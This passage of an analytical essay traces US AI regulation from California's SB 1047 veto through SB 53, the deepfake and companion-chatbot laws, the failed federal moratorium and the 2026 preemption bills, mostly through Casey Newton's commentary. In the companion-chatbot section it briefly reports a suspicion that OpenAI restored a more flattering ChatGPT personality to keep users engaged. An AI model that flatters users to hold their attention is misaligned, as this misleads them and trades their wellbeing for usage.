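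The weakest part of Newton's case, in hindsight, was his expectation that Biden's executive order would provide "at least some defense" in the near term. He overestimated the order, which did not require companies to run tests. The Republican Party had also promised to repeal it in its July 2024 platform, adopted a month before Newton's column, and Trump later did so. A California statute would have survived the change of president.

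He preferred a single national rule to "encouraging 50 states to all experiment with their own risk models." Wiener had to answer the same objection that month on a Lawfare podcast that discussed whether states or the federal government should regulate AI (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024). The bill's drafters had tried to limit conflict with federal rules. They used the same compute threshold as Biden's executive order, required the state's audit rules to be consistent with federal guidance, and added a clause under which the bill would not apply where federal law preempted it, so a national standard passed by Congress could have replaced California's.

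But Congress had no such standard ready, and Newton had blamed it a year earlier for failing to act on social media. In practice, the choice in 2024 was between a state law and no binding safety law. His worry that other states would copy the bill was reasonable, since they often follow California, but it would have been more persuasive if he had named a federal bill worth waiting for.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had worked at OpenAI, backed the bill in *In Support of SB 1047*. He counted Hinton, Bengio and Musk among its supporters and reported that Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newton was therefore cooler toward SB 1047 than Anthropic was, about five months before his partner went to work there.

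### The veto and the narrower bills

Lofgren had pointed to more than 30 other AI bills before the legislature, including bills on pornographic deepfakes and AI in election advertising, and Newton ended the August column by saying he suspected Newsom was more likely to sign those. The legislature sent Newsom 38 AI bills that session, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Newsom signed 18, including bills on both of those subjects, as Newton had expected. He later cited that number in his own defense in KQED's *Newsom's Tightrope Walk Between AI Regulation and Silicon Valley Cash*. Two broader proposals never reached the governor, according to KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*. One would have made developers label AI-generated content, and the other would have banned discrimination by AI tools used in employment decisions.

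Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. TheZvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* reprints the veto message with comments. In it, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when it was doing something basic. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wrote that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

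Newsom and Newton both wanted more evidence, but their other reasons conflict. Newton thought the bill was too early and that a state was the wrong body to write these rules. Newsom defended California's right to write them and suggested that the bill covered too little.

Newton doubted the governor's explanation, and wrote in his October column that, as far as he could tell, almost nobody thought Newsom believed it. Aaronson, in *Sad times for AI safety*, called the explanation "disingenuous" and said that neither side took it seriously. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a governor who thought the bill was too narrow could have signed it and asked for more. Technology companies and the California Chamber of Commerce had lobbied him hard, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had warned that the bill would "kill California tech."

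Many of the bill's supporters wrote to Newton to call the veto reckless. He predicted that Newsom would sign another version, perhaps as early as the following year, especially if the next models were more dangerous, but he neither joined the criticism nor defended Newsom. He and Roose also discussed the veto that week on the Hard Fork episode *Can California Regulate A.I.?* (2024). The episode notes said SB 1047 "would have curtailed the growth of the technology," which is harsher than anything Newton wrote in August, and that the episode would also cover the 18 laws that had received less attention.

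### Deepfakes and the First Amendment

Those 18 laws were the main subject of Platformer's *Can AI regulation survive the First Amendment?*, which Newton published in early October. He thought they might be the most sweeping package yet on the misuse of generative AI, and he approved of their focus on harm that was already happening, but he worried that some of them restricted speech.

Three of the laws dealt with elections. One required political advertisers to disclose their use of generative AI. Another, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes and let users report them. The third, AB 2839, punished people who distributed deceptive deepfakes close to an election. Newsom had suggested that California could use it against a fake video of Kamala Harris that Musk had reposted. Christopher Kohls, who made the video, sued the day after Newsom signed the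 law.

On October 2, federal judge John Mendez blocked almost all of AB 2839. He left in force a requirement to label audio-only deepfakes, which Kohls had not challenged. He accepted that California had a strong interest in honest elections, but held that fear of manipulated media did not entitle lawmakers to override the long tradition of parody and satire. He also noted that people harmed by a fake could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy.

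Newton sympathized with the judge. He thought the Harris video was obvious satire, and that the First Amendment should protect satire even when it is less obvious. He also quoted Rick Hasen, a law professor at UCLA, who thought the ruling was too blunt because a law that only required labels on AI-generated election content could well be constitutional. Newton hoped an appeals court might take a more nuanced view. The next rulings went further against the state. In August 2025 Mendez struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, and then ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment.

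These rulings complicate Newton's preference for narrower bills. Lofgren had told Newsom that such bills had "a firmer evidentiary basis" than SB 1047, and Newton had repeated this approvingly. But laws against deepfakes regulate speech, which courts protect strongly, while SB 1047 mostly regulated how companies test and secure their products. Developers might still have challenged its requirement to publish a safety plan as compelled speech, but the rest of the bill would probably have been easier to defend than AB 2839.

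Newton warned other states that courts might find some of the most obvious protections against AI unconstitutional. He listed state technology laws that courts had already found unconstitutional, including laws that made pornography sites check their visitors' ages, but the Supreme Court later upheld a Texas law of this kind in June 2025.

### SB 53

Newton's prediction about Newsom came true on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after the veto, when the governor signed SB 53. Newsom had convened a group of experts, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, to propose a better approach. They published their final report in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. In an analysis, the California State Assembly called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch."

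SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish whistleblowers. Wiener gave up the kill switch, testing before launch and third-party audits, according to Paul, Weiss' *Legislative Developments*. The penalties are also lighter, at up to $1 million per violation instead of a share of training costs. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called SB 53 "watered-down" while the legislature was still considering it.

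Newton and Roose discussed SB 53 on Hard Fork on October 17. According to a summary of the episode, *California Regulates A.I. Companions + OpenAI Investigates Its Critics* (2025), they found the law toothless and thought it mostly wrote existing voluntary practices into law without addressing their main concerns about AI. The summary does not separate Newton's remarks from Roose's, so it is weaker evidence of Newton's position than a column would be. But it counts against the idea that his partner's job at Anthropic was guiding him, because Anthropic had endorsed the bill.

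As far as the public record shows, Newton has not said he was wrong about SB 1047. But his complaint about SB 53 is hard to reconcile with his view in 2024. SB 53 is weak largely because Wiener removed the parts of SB 1047 that would have constrained a lab. Newton could reconcile the two positions by saying that the danger had grown since 2024, or that he had always wanted strict rules and objected only to a state writing them.

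### Companion chatbots and the Calvin subpoena

The same episode covered SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about harming themselves, and must share it with the state's Department of Public Health. They must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI and restrict sexually explicit images for minors. That week Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would relax limits it had placed on ChatGPT over mental health concerns. The hosts suspected the company was trying to keep people using the product by bringing back a more flattering personality.

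Newsom also had to decide on a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that did not meet certain safety criteria. *California Becomes Frontline in Battle Over AI Companions* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that child-safety and consumer advocates mostly preferred AB 1064, while several industry groups backed SB 243. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 after the trade group TechNet ran advertisements against it, according to KQED. The outcome was again consistent with Newton's 2024 observation that narrower bills have better odds with this governor.

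The hosts were warmer about AB 1043. Under that law, a parent enters a child's age when setting up a phone, and the phone passes it on to app stores. They preferred this to making people upload identity documents. Newton had objected in 2023 that state age-check laws were eroding privacy, and this method answers part of his complaint because it collects less information.

Their guest was Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small advocacy group that had supported SB 53. He had also argued for SB 1047, which he considered a modest bill. As part of its legal fight with Musk, who was suing to stop the company from becoming a for-profit business, OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin for his communications about the restructuring and about SB 53. TheZvi called this "paranoid lawfare" in *OpenAI #15*.

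OpenAI suspected that Musk or Mark Zuckerberg was secretly funding or directing Encode. Calvin denied it on the show and said the company was trying to intimidate its critics. A question about Musk's money was somewhat relevant to OpenAI's lawsuit with him, but it is much harder to see why the company needed Calvin's communications about a California safety bill. Some OpenAI employees were uncomfortable with the demand.

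## The attempts to block state AI laws

In the spring of 2025, while Wiener was working on SB 53, Republicans in Congress nearly made laws like it unenforceable for ten years. Their attempt failed in July, but Trump and his allies have kept looking for other ways to limit state AI laws.

### The ten-year moratorium

The ban was a short provision in Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the House passed on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214. Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) explained in *Will a Moratorium on State AI Laws Advance in the US Senate* that it would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for a decade. It exempted laws of general application, such as ordinary fraud law.

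Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, instead of the 60 votes it usually takes to end debate. But the Senate's Byrd rule lets members strike provisions that have little to do with spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the ban a condition of federal funding. His version added $500 million to BEAD, a federal program that pays for broadband in poorly served areas, and required states that wanted a share to suspend their AI laws. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, called the new money a "fig leaf" in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* and expected the Senate's parliamentarian to reject the provision, but she allowed it.

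Cruz then ran short of votes. Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin rebelled, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Cruz offered Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including certain protections for children and for performers' voices and likenesses. Blackburn accepted, but withdrew her support within about a day and proposed removing the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. The margin overstates opposition to the ban, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed.

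The moratorium would have preempted state laws without setting a federal standard. Charlie Bullock, who studies AI law at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". Trump had already revoked Biden's reporting rules, so frontier labs would have had almost no binding duties specific to AI. Congress could still have imposed some, but companies would have had less reason to support a federal law once state laws no longer applied to them.

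### Why Republicans objected

Newton covered the Republican revolt in June 2025 in Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety*. According to the subtitle, "a looming 10-year ban on any AI regulation at all" was making even the right nervous about what might go wrong. This overstated the ban, which applied only to states. When Trump revived the idea in November, Newton followed up in Platformer with *How Trump is converting Republicans to AI safety*. The push had the right "talking like effective altruists," according to its subtitle, a reference to people whose philanthropic movement has long funded work on the danger of AI catastrophe.

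The Republicans who objected had several motives, only some of which fit these headlines. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for the budget bill, but said in early June that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no. The lawyer Corbin Barthold pointed out on a podcast from FIRE, a free-speech group, that the bill, which passed the House by one vote, would have failed if she had read it. Greene's main complaint was that the ban violated states' rights. She also said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years and that tying the states' hands could be dangerous, which is closer to Newton's theme.

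Blackburn said the provision could let technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives. She wanted Congress to pass its own child-safety and privacy laws before it blocked state ones. Her objection did not depend on AI continuing to improve. She later proposed a single federal rulebook for AI, so she was not opposed to preemption as such.

Hawley is the best example of what Newton described. In the spring he had argued that states should be free to try different rules. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing, partly to assess the risk of people losing control of an AI system. Because of his bill, the November headline was better supported than the June headline had been.

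Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, said in the institute's *Maga vs AI* that some Republicans were still angry at technology executives for removing Trump from their platforms, and that a growing group of conservatives doubted the benefits of innovation in general. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, made a states' rights argument against Trump's next attempt to block state AI laws. In a clip played on WNYC's *Trump's Effort to Ban State AI Laws*, he said it amounted to "putting every state in handcuffs."

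These differences affect which deals could win Republicans over. An exemption for child-safety laws might satisfy Blackburn, but it would not address DeSantis's objection to Washington overruling the states or Hawley's fear of advanced AI.

### Trump's December 2025 order

In November 2025 Trump called for "one Federal Standard" on AI to replace 50 different state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republicans tried and failed that fall to add preemption to must-pass bills. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead.

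At the signing, Trump said developers needed "a central source of approval," according to Hendrix's *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (2025). But the order set up no approval process and no standard for companies to meet. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Tomorrow's Mess*, it began a 90-day review to identify "onerous" state laws and created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, much as Cruz had tried to do. A guest on WNYC pointed out that Trump could not regulate AI companies this way but could make it very hard for states to do so. The order was closer to the failed moratorium than to the national standard Trump had called for.

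Trump's executive order against state AI laws had mixed results. Trump had singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado later replaced it with a version that Bullock described as less onerous and friendlier to business. But New York enacted a law on frontier models the same month Trump signed the order, and Illinois followed in 2026 with one that requires outside audits.

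In the order, Trump also told his advisers to recommend a federal law, and the White House published its framework for one in March 2026. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers for other people's illegal use of their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection. The White House advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. On illegal use, it sided with developers in the debate Newton had examined in 2024 over whether to blame an AI or its user.

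In May 2026 Newton wrote in Platformer that a moratorium on most state AI laws "now seems even less likely to pass than it was before." He thought the backlash against data centers was putting the administration at odds with its own voters, and that the people who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible were losing influence. He also noted an Axios report that Trump officials were pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety and transparency bills. The administration would have had less need to lobby state legislators over individual bills if it had been confident of blocking state laws through Congress.

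Newton's prediction has held up for a moratorium with no federal rules attached. But the alarm over Mythos he was writing about also helped produce a more serious attempt to preempt state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to join him, and wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her.

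### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft of their Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire independent auditors, who would inspect them twice a year. All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, which would also license the auditors. In return, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. This restriction and the federal reporting and audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

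Bullock thought the draft was the best federal plan for frontier AI yet proposed. It would give CAISI $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules. But he concluded that, as written, it would do more harm than good, mainly because it would override too many state laws.

The dispute is over what counts as "development," which the draft defined to include training, fine-tuning and the decision whether a model is safe to release. DLA Piper expected state laws on companion chatbots to survive, because the draft exempted what happens after release. Bullock was less certain, because a court might treat a chatbot law as a rule about development if a company can realistically obey it only by changing how it trains the model. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated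 slaughterhouses, a power federal law reserved to the federal government. He also thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

Bullock also found weaknesses in the federal duties. The draft did not make clear what would happen to a lab that hired an auditor and then ignored its advice. It protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law or regulations. SB 1047 would also have protected employees who reported a serious danger even when their company had broken no law.

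A House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026).

In July the sponsors introduced a revised version of its main provisions as the FRONTIER Act. They had narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases, and won the support of the advocacy group Public Knowledge. The national standard would now cover transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). This is close to the exchange Bullock had recommended, in which Congress would replace state laws on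 catastrophic risk with federal rules and leave other state laws alone. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the new rules.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption usually start with the burden of following many different laws. *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation*, a letter from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, regretted the moratorium's defeat and argued that a shifting patchwork of state laws would hamper innovation for little benefit. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, who backed the draft, warned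 that such a patchwork could make the country fall behind China.

This argument is weaker for frontier labs than it sounds. The transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical, according to Bullock, so a lab can do much of the compliance work once. The argument is stronger for companies that face many different laws on chatbots, hiring or deepfakes, but the FRONTIER Act would do little for them because it deals with catastrophic risk.

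The better argument for blocking state laws is that states cannot supervise frontier labs well. Bullock cited Illinois, whose law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards but does not explicitly empower an agency to write any. AI companies choose and pay their auditors, so auditors could compete to be lenient. Under California's SB 53, Elon Musk's xAI met its legal duty with a short, general safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. A federal agency could set minimum standards and revoke a bad auditor's license. It would need years to build expertise, which is a reason to begin before an emergency. Bullock wanted a proper law to replace improvised responses like the government's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026.

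There is also a democratic argument. Obernolte and Trahan pointed out that companies build AI systems "in one state" and people use them "in all 50," so protection should not depend on where someone lives. California's rules can also affect people elsewhere who cannot vote for its legislators.

Opponents reply that a federal agency would protect people only if it did its job, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. They also doubt that Congress would keep the rules up to date. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, so broad preemption could leave the country with rules written for the models of 2026 as models improve. Congress could avoid this by setting a federal minimum and letting states go further, but companies would then lose the uniformity that makes them willing to accept federal duties.

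In 2024, Newton argued that a single national rule would be better than 50 state experiments. His dislike of the moratorium is consistent with that, because the moratorium offered no national rule. In his May 2026 column, he described the campaign against state laws as the administration acting on its dismissive talk about safety. His case against SB 1047 is harder to reconcile with this, because without that bill labs also faced no binding federal safety rules once Trump had revoked Biden's order.

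Anthropic also opposed the moratorium, so Newton's conflict of interest is relevant. But he had an independent reason to dislike a ban that put nothing in place of state laws, since he had earlier complained about Congress's failure to regulate social media. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would be a better test of his views, because it offered the national rule he had wanted in exchange for state laws he had thought unwise. He does not appear to have published an opinion on it.

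### Preemption in December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws. The most ambitious attempt that fall was in the Senate, where Cruz was negotiating with Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized a Reuters report on their talks. The bill would override state AI laws, but also require the most advanced developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe.

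A company could challenge that decision in federal court, but the power to make it would still be stronger than the one in SB 1047, which would have required California's attorney general to persuade a judge before stopping a release. Only 15 months earlier, Cruz had pushed for a moratorium with no federal safety duties. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiators disagreed over who should test the models and that the talks had stalled by September 29.

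Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Senate Democrats were already debating how to regulate AI quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, wants to require independent evaluations of leading AI companies and make the companies legally liable for the risks they create (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, 2026).

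Democrats would still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Trump has wanted preemption since 2025, so Democrats will probably have to offer some limit on state laws to get federal safety rules.
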